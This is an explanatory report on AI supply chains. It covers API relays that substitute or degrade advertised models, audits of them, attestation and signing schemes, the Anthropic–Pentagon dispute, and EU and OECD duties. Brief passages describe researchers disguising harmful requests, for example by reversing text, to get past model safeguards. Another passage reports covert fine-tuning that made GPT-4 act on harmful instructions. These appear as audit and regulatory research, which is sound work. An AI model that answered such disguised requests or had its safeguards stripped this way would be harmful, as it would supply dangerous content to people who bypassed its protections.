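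Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but were more than 25% further from the reference than the official service was. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so chance can't explain the eleven mismatches.

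Only some of the 11 mismatches look like attempts to save money. Four endpoints matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Others look like clear downgrades. One service's GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two services' DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the version that doesn't reason before it answers.

Some of the fingerprint matches are doubtful. On two services, the fingerprint of the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. GLM-4-9B could hardly have done so well, since the similarly small Qwen model got only about 3% right. Either the fingerprinting was wrong or the services used different models for different requests.

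The most worrying result came from endpoints whose fingerprints matched the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three shadow services, although one was suspiciously far from the reference. But on questions from an American medical licensing exam, the official model got 83.82% right and the shadow versions about 37%. One question described a woman in labour with major bleeding who asked to be transferred to another hospital. The correct answer was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. The official model chose it in all three attempts, while all three shadow services got it wrong every time.

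Zhang and colleagues think the services may have used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, the developer's tests would be a poor guide to the quality of the services' answers, even though the model was genuine.

The researchers also disguised harmful requests in several ways to get past the models' safeguards, and used another model to score how harmful the answers were. When they reversed the characters in a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions about 0.67. With another method, one service's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official version 0.02, both very low scores.

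The shadow versions of Gemini may have seemed safer because models with less reasoning are worse at reading reversed text, rather than because they were better at refusing. Either way, a researcher who tested Gemini through one of these services would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it was. Some of the 187 papers could contain this error, but the audit covered only three of the 17 services and can't show how many.

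### Ten commercial gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten unnamed commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. It checks whether the answers look like those of the advertised model, whether the model retains the earlier parts of a long conversation, whether the bill is right, and how much response times vary. The tests pointed to practices that the gateways did not disclose in their public documents.

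For the first check, the researchers wrote 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. They had each model set out its reasoning in numbered fields, so that a program could compare features such as the number of steps and the use of mathematical notation. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the developers' own services. On fresh answers from those services, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968 out of 1. This score combines the share of a model's answers that its classifier identifies with the share of the classifier's matches that are correct.

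For the memory check, the researchers told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO. They changed the subject, later switched the favourite toy to Transformers, and asked about these facts at three points in 25 turns. They did this five times, for a total of 15 checks per model. The table shows five of the ten gateways.

| | GPT-4o answers that matched | GPT-5 answers that matched | Memory checks passed, GPT-4o | Overcharge, GPT-4o |
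|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 98% | 97% | 15 | None |
| Gateway 1 | 47% | 13% | 13 | None |
| Gateway 2 | 62% | 48% | 6 | None |
| Gateway 3 | 86% | 35% | 13 | None |
| Gateway 4 | 90% | 92% | 11 | 63% |
| Gateway 5 | 93% | 97% | 15 | None |

Gateway 5 was almost indistinguishable from the official service, so reselling a model doesn't have to degrade it. Gateway 1 had the worst matches, and its response times varied much more than the official service's. Lin and colleagues treat this variation only as supporting evidence, because a busy server could also cause it.

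Gateway 3 did fairly well with GPT-4o and badly with GPT-5, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. An audit programme for gateways would have to certify each model separately, much as the Responsible Minerals Initiative certifies each metal at a smelter.

Gateway 2's poor memory could mean that it cut off the beginning of long conversations to save money or used a weaker model. GPT-4o mini, for example, passed only eight of the 15 checks even on OpenAI's own service. If the gateway was cutting off early text, it could also have removed a wrapper's safety instructions, which usually come at the start. A children's toy might then lose its list of forbidden topics halfway through a chat.

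Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported usage implied for GPT-4o. One overcharged by 7.6%, and Gateway 4 charged $11.09 instead of $6.81. Customers could not tell from the invoice alone whether a gateway served the advertised models. Gateway 1 billed correctly, but its answers mostly didn't match those models, while Gateway 4's mostly did.

### Why passing once isn't enough

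A gateway can change its supplier at any time without telling anyone. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and retested them 11 to 18 days later. It compared their answers to 25 factual and reasoning questions with fresh answers from the official services.

In the first round, nine of the 20 relays gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model. The researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model, and found that five no longer differed from the official service and two had begun to. One relay's Astra scored slightly above the official model in the first round and about 25 percentage points below it in the second. It then sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, which suggests that an older model answered part of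 the time.

Some of the seven changes may be noise. Three of the five differences that disappeared had been small, and the researchers didn't measure how often the official services would fail a comparison with themselves. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 25 points.

A gateway can also mix models. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model. Their test detected the substitution every time when Luna gave all the answers, 78% of the time when it gave half, and only 4% of the time when it gave a quarter. An auditor using this test would almost certainly pass a relay that sent a quarter of its requests to the wrong model.

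Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner's everyday questions would be harder to spot, because an auditor can keep rewording them and mix them with normal traffic. Bruckner has not yet tested whether the fingerprints still work when the questions are reworded.

Wu and colleagues also found problems that a test of model identity would miss. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. The relays may have added long hidden instructions or reported false numbers. Four relays returned tool calls, which are instructions for the customer's software to carry out an action, even though the request had forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of these calls in the first round and none in the second. All of them were harmless or unexecuted,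 but an application that executed such calls automatically could be at risk.

Price is a weak guide to whether a gateway serves the model it sells. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged that price or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but they had only three services to compare. A very low price is probably a warning sign, but a high price doesn't guarantee that buyers get the model they paid for.

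### Attestation by secure hardware

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust way to prove which model is running. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. When the software and model load, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of them changes. The processor signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, and the customer can then compare the hash with that of the genuine model. This process, called attestation, doesn't require the developer to reveal the model.

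The slowdown from the secure mode seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with 64 requests at a time, the secure mode reduced total output by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A frontier model spread over many chips might slow down more.

The developer or cloud platform would have to adopt this, because an ordinary gateway doesn't run the model. The developer or platform would also have to publish the hashes and let outsiders inspect enough of its software to know what they represent. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that attestation also moves trust to the chip maker, and that the existing method works only on certain graphics processors. The method doesn't work on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips, which is a serious gap because Google and Amazon run two of the three main cloud platforms.

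Attestation at the cloud platform doesn't stop a gateway from editing the answer afterwards. To prevent or detect such edits, the gateway would have to run its forwarding software in secure hardware, or the answer would need a signature that fails verification if anyone changes the text.

### Signed responses

A developer signs an answer by attaching a code that only its private key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check this signature. If the signature covers the request, the model's name and the answer, a gateway can't attach it to another model's output or reuse it for a different question.

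*FlashProve-Next* objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. This objection is strong when a customer suspects the developer of serving a weaker model, but it matters much less when the suspect is a gateway, because the developer signs the receipt. The developer's signature would be good evidence that its own service had produced the answer, and it would require no special hardware.

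*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link requests and answers across several intermediaries, using existing request formats. To make adoption easier for services, the scheme is not designed to prove which model ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines signatures with attestation, so one signature covers the model, its instructions, the inputs and the output. The second design would prove more, but it needs more cooperation from whoever runs the model.

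Legitimate gateways sometimes change a request, for example by translating it into another developer's format or adding instructions. If the signature covers only the changed version, it won't match what the customer sent. Wu and colleagues therefore want the record to include any disclosed additions, the customer's restrictions on tools, and the tokens billed. Customers could not detect hidden instructions or a false bill from a signature on the answer alone.

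The developer would have to sign the answers, the gateway would have to pass the signatures on intact, and the wrapper would have to check them. The developer has the most influence over whether this happens. OpenAI, for example, could make passing on signatures a condition of the approval it already requires of gateways and resellers.

### Published routing

A gateway can disclose its routing without new hardware or a common signature format. It only has to state which company and model version handled each request, and announce any substitute it uses when the first choice is busy. This relies on the gateway's honesty, but it gives customers a specific claim to test. Bruckner could compare suppliers on OpenRouter only because OpenRouter names them. A false routing record would also be easier to challenge under a contract than a vague promise of "access to" a model.

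Developers could require this of authorised resellers, and large customers could demand it before they buy. Academic conferences could ask authors which service they used, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The tax app's owner could at least see from a published route which firms handle customers' questions, but the customers would learn this only if the app displayed it.

Shadow services have good reasons to refuse all of this. If a signed answer contained a request number, anyone who received it could report it to the developer, which could then find and close the pooled account behind it. A relay would therefore want to remove the signature even when it served the real model. Its customers would notice the missing signature, but many of them can't buy from the developer and would probably accept the answer anyway.

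## Claude, Palantir and the US military

Relay stations avoid a developer's rules by hiding their customers, but the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had no need to hide. It used Anthropic's model Claude through another company's software, on networks that Anthropic couldn't see. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on that use, the department barred Anthropic from its supply chain.

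### Who supplied whom

The integrator was Palantir, an American company that makes data analysis software for governments and businesses. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, hosted on Amazon's cloud. Palantir also supplies the military with Maven, a system that helps officers select targets. The chain therefore probably ran from Anthropic through Amazon and Palantir to the Pentagon. Anthropic also signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years, but an officer using Maven had no contract with Anthropic.

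Anthropic's current usage policy bans the use of Claude in software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people without their consent, and gives battlefield management as an example. Read literally, these bans would rule out much of what Maven does. However, Anthropic can agree different limits with a government customer if it judges those limits and the available safeguards adequate.

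Anthropic has made such exceptions for some time. An early exception let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation. By 2026 agencies were also using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access*. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, says the military used Claude under the usage policy and a government addendum, which together still prohibited uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance.

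Anthropic also built a version of the model, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, partly because the ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material. With Claude Gov, some of the protection therefore moved from the model to the contract.

Anthropic's usage policy formally covers Palantir's users too, but Anthropic relied on its partners to relay the terms and on the military to follow them. Palantir was in a weak position to enforce the terms because it would have had to discipline its own customer.

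### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon accepted these terms for more than a year. In September 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, it demanded for the first time that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law didn't yet adequately address what AI can do with huge amounts of information about people.

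Both sides agreed that the military should obey the law. Anthropic's two conditions therefore mattered only for uses that were legal, or that the Pentagon's lawyers considered legal. They disagreed about whether a supplier could set a stricter standard than the law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation, but also told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

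The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when the Pentagon's chief negotiator emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation. A memo of 6 March gave the military and its contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work and required contracting officers to write the restriction into all current and future contracts.

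A developer's main sanction against a customer that breaks its rules is to withdraw its product. In this case the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, and it had the power to make its other suppliers do the same. Its ban was in effect a flow-down clause in thousands of defence contracts, backed by the threat of losing military business. Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its own two restrictions. Even withdrawing Claude might not have worked, given the threat to commandeer it.

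### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The results conflict.

| | Under a law specific to the Pentagon | Under the 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation provisionally | 8 April: left it in force during the case |
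| Main ruling | August: found it unlawful | 25 September: upheld it, 2-1 |
| Next step | Likely government appeal | 13 October: Anthropic requested a rehearing |

In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

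The August ruling in San Francisco was much more favourable to Anthropic. The court found that the other designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. In a September filing, summarised in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government argued that this ruling didn't help Anthropic in Washington because the two designations were separate actions.

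*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington judges then found "ample support" for the designation before them. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

In its request for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse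 bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

On the civilian side of the government, meanwhile, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, expanded its agreement for Claude in October. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies get 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase. Defence contractors, however, may not use Claude on Pentagon projects.

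### Control of a model after delivery

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over military operations. A memo by the Pentagon's chief negotiator called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. The memo cited Anthropic's usage restrictions, its conduct in the negotiations and its executives' public statements.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't do this. Once a partner platform has deployed Claude for military operations, Anthropic has no access to the model, no monitoring tools and no "direct visibility into how the model is being used". It can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests every version before using it. Anthropic added that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

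Anthropic also objected that Congress wrote the 2018 law with covert foreign threats in mind, such as Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment. The law normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond, but the Pentagon invoked an exception for urgent cases. Anthropic thought the claim of urgency was hard to reconcile with the order to keep supplying Claude for six months. It also pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so.

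The Pentagon's fear has some basis, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could in principle build in behaviour that the government's tests miss. But the same is true of any company that supplies a closed model, so this is no reason to consider a developer that asks for restrictions more dangerous than one that accepts every use. In March the San Francisco judge noted that the negotiator's memo gave no reason to think Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. The appeals court's majority nevertheless accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

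Anthropic's best defence was that it could not enforce its own usage policy. The ability to monitor Claude on military networks or switch it off would have strengthened the policy, but also the case for calling Anthropic a risk. Other developers that sell to the military now have a reason not to ask for such access.

The arrangement also removes the main advantage AI developers have over phone brands, because requests no longer go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner can monitor. A model on a military network is more like a shipment of ore, which the supplier can no longer track after delivery.

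### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). He could describe how the system was supposed to work, but he apparently couldn't check what had happened in Minab. His earlier assurance to the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed an operation has the same weakness, because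 such a case could have occurred without anyone telling him.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed on old data, and over-reliance is its users' mistake. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so it isn't publicly known whether Claude had any part in choosing the target.

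Even if Claude did help select the school, the strike may not have crossed either of the lines Anthropic defended. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not fully autonomous, and the other restriction concerns surveillance of Americans. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once, so each could have spent longer than that on a target, but some approvals could still have been brief. Anthropic cannot observe how carefully an officer reviews a target, just as it cannot check whether the tax app's accountant reads the advice.

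Secrecy makes this harder to correct than it would be in a civilian product. PIRG could buy a talking bear and question it for an hour, but outside researchers can't buy Maven to test which model it runs or what instructions Palantir has added. Security clearances alone don't give a developer access either. Anthropic's staff and facilities received Top Secret clearances after 18 months of vetting, but the company still couldn't see how the military used Claude. It would have needed a contract that gave it reports or access to records. Without one, it depends on the Pentagon to investigate itself and publish the results.

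### What GSA asks of resellers

GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for government purchases of AI. The clause applies to contracts that GSA administers, not to military contracts in general, but it shows how a government can hold a reseller responsible for the developer whose AI it sells.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March, during the dispute with Anthropic. It made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company that directly or indirectly provided the AI, even if that company wasn't a subcontractor. It also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which was similar to what the Pentagon had demanded. The draft prohibited the AI from refusing requests on the basis of its provider's "discretionary policies", although it didn't require anyone to retrain a model. A reseller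 of Claude could therefore have been in breach if Claude had refused a request because of Anthropic's rules.

GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The second draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own flow-down clause. Pullin and colleagues objected that contractors would still have to secure compliance from companies that had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract.

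The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the main contractor remains responsible for implementing it and must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, not just exercise due diligence. But the flow-down terms are narrower than in June and apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for such a rule, saying that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model.

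All three versions make the reseller answer for its suppliers' compliance with the government's terms, so the obligation passes upstream, as it does in a mineral supply chain. None of them makes the reseller enforce the developer's usage policy against the government. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their due diligence. This is similar to the evidence used in mineral supply chains. A reseller usually has far fewer suppliers to question than a phone brand, but it may be no better at checking their answers.

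The final clause also overrides any conflicting commercial terms. Carahsoft's 2025 contract file bound government buyers to Anthropic's usage policy, but under the new clause that requirement would apply only where it doesn't conflict with the government's terms. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards. This could protect users from a developer that quietly relaxes its rules, if the developer tells the reseller.

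The clause may not reach a developer in Anthropic's position. The final version defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that delivers a model to a closed government network and never sees a request does none of these things, so the flow-down terms would apparently not pass from the integrator to the developer.

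## Duties along the chain in the EU AI Act and the OECD guidance

GSA's clause covers only companies that sell AI to the US government. The European Union's AI Act applies across the European market and imposes duties on most kinds of firm in the chain, whatever their contracts say. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times, and in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties that matter for wrappers.

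### Who has which duties

Under the Act, the developer of a model such as Claude is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds a product on the model and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system, and a business that uses the product is the "deployer". One firm can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of both its models and ChatGPT.

Most of the Act's requirements for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. In Reed and colleagues' summary, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check the quality of the data it enters, monitor the system, keep logs, and stop using the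 system if risks emerge.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

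Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. Developers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. So a wrapper may already be entitled to a developer's documentation, but the high-risk duties that the documentation is supposed to help it meet do not apply for another year.

### What developers must pass on

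The current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a developer to make documentation available to companies that intend to build its model into an AI system. The documentation must be enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement doesn't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

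The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give wrappers. This includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence, its architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the origin of its training data. It also includes "the acceptable use policies applicable". European law therefore requires developers to tell wrappers about their usage policies, but this rule doesn't require wrappers to obey those policies or pass them on to users, so developers still depend on contracts for that.

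Unlike a flow-down clause, this duty requires the developer to give the wrapper the documentation whether or not the two have a contract. Formally, a gateway between them doesn't have to pass anything on. But a developer can't send documents to a company it has never heard of, so in practice the wrapper may have to look for them itself.

The minimum information for wrappers is also fairly modest. Developers must record their model evaluation results in a separate file for regulators, but that minimum doesn't include those results. Developers may also withhold trade secrets. Reed and colleagues add that the information is generic. A developer must document known biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

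### When a customer becomes a provider

A firm can acquire a provider's duties without building an AI system. According to *Art. 25 AI Act*, a page by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, this happens if the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it.

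The chatbot's original provider then no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this work by adding a sentence to its terms, which gives it a reason to ban high-risk uses on paper even if it does little to prevent them.

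A related rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The earlier list of supplies covered by this rule, which CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) reproduces, did not mention AI models. The Omnibus added them and made breaches of both rules punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A supplier can't avoid the written agreement by banning high-risk uses. But the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains both rules, so neither applies to hiring tools until December 2027.

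A company that changes the model itself may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to Freshfields.

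The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, another company would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it before being presumed the provider of a new one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. At 1%, the company would use 6 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of the threshold. A wrapper that only writes a system prompt uses no training compute.

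A company can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4, through OpenAI's own service, to act on harmful instructions, and another in which ordinary, harmless training data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. The computing power used in a modification is therefore a poor measure of how much safety it removes. The Commission judges cases individually, so it could still treat a dangerous modification that used little computing power as significant, but a company that relied on the threshold would not expect this.

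### A hiring tool bought through a gateway

Suppose a French company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a German employer uses it. The tool runs on an American model that the French company buys through a gateway. The French company is a wrapper, and because it built the tool for hiring, it is also the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

| Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Applies from | How it can fail |
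|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wrapper | Documentation of the model, including the usage policy | August 2025 | The developer may not know that the wrapper exists |
| Supplier, here probably the gateway | Wrapper | A written agreement on information and technical access | December 2027 | The gateway may know little about the model |
| Wrapper | Employer | A system that meets the high-risk rules, with instructions for use | December 2027 | The wrapper can't warn of faults it doesn't know about |
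| Employer | Applicants | Notice that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them | December 2027 | The notice doesn't have to name the model or its developer |

The Act covers companies that place models on the European market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the American developer can't avoid its duty by being abroad. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product for Europe, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there. If the developer had excluded Europe and the gateway sold access to the French company anyway, the French company could become responsible for a model it knows very little about.

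The Act's duties are weakest at the gateway, because a service that only forwards requests doesn't fit well under the rules for model providers or those for companies that supply AI systems. CERRE notes more generally that real chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The written-agreement rule probably covers the gateway, since it supplies a service that the hiring tool uses, but the gateway can promise only the information and access it has. It is less clear whether the developer must sign an agreement too, since it supplies the model but has no contract with the French company.

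Even complete documentation describes only the model that the French company ordered. If the gateway sometimes substituted a cheaper model, the company's assessment and documentation would not cover it, and the employer would be following instructions written for a different model.

Supervision would also be split. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. In this example, the AI Office would oversee the American developer's duties, while national authorities would oversee the hiring tool and the employer. If a fault in the model caused the tool to treat some applicants unfairly, the AI Office and the national authorities would have to share information to find the cause.

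The French company might avoid the high-risk duties for a while. They don't apply to a system that is on the market before 2 December 2027, or to identical copies sold later, unless its design changes significantly after that date. This gives the company a good reason to launch early. But companies that make wrappers often replace the underlying model, and a new model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long.

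### What regulators can enforce

The high-risk duties in this example have no enforcement record because they don't apply yet. The Commission has had its powers over model developers for four months. On 31 July 2026, the Commission confirmed that it would begin enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. Its procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and imposing fines followed on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, but it is too early to tell whether these powers will improve the documentation that wrappers receive.

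Since 2 December 2026, product makers have been subject to a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

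A wrapper that sells an image generator therefore needs adequate safeguards, either its own or the developer's, such as filters, refusal training or abuse detection. The developer's usage policy alone isn't enough. Outsiders can also test such safeguards easily.

Reed and colleagues identify a perverse incentive in duties that depend on monitoring. A company that watches its AI closely collects evidence that regulators could use against it, while one that hardly looks can plead ignorance. The employer in the example will have to monitor its hiring tool, but it may prefer to monitor only as closely as the law requires.

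### The OECD's steps for minerals and for AI

The AI Act regulates particular products and models, whereas the OECD sets out a general method of due diligence. The OECD's 2011 minerals guidance, the framework used in most American conflict minerals filings, has five steps. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, has six.

| Minerals guidance | AI guidance |
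|---|---|
| 1. Establish strong management systems | 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems |
| 2. Identify and assess risks in the supply chain | 2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm |
| 3. Respond to those risks | 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm |
| 4. Arrange independent audits at chosen points in the chain | 4. Track what the company has done and the results |
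| 5. Report on due diligence | 5. Communicate what the company has done about the harm |
| | 6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate |

The OECD took the AI steps from its general guidance for all industries rather than directly from the minerals text, but four of them closely match the minerals steps. The main omission is the independent audit. Smelter audits were based on the fourth minerals step, whereas under the fourth AI step each company is expected to track its own work. A company could hire an auditor to do this, but the six steps don't identify a choke point, such as the cloud platforms, where an outsider should check on everyone's behalf.

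The last AI step, remedying harm, has no direct counterpart in the five minerals steps. For example, if a hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants, the employer might reconsider them and the wrapper company might help identify them. The OECD thinks its approach adds most on remedy and on consulting the people affected, because other AI frameworks cover both less thoroughly.

The guidance also covers more of the chain than a usage policy does. According to G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*, the guidance's scope runs from the extraction of critical minerals and the sourcing of data to the effects on end users. A company that followed it fully would ask both where the tantalum in its servers came from and how its customers used its model.

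*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* describes the text as "internationally agreed, government-backed", but both the guidance and the standards behind it are voluntary. Its practical examples are not a checklist, and the OECD says companies that meaningfully apply existing AI risk frameworks can already meet many of its expectations. This makes the guidance easy to adopt, but some companies may adopt it without changing much.

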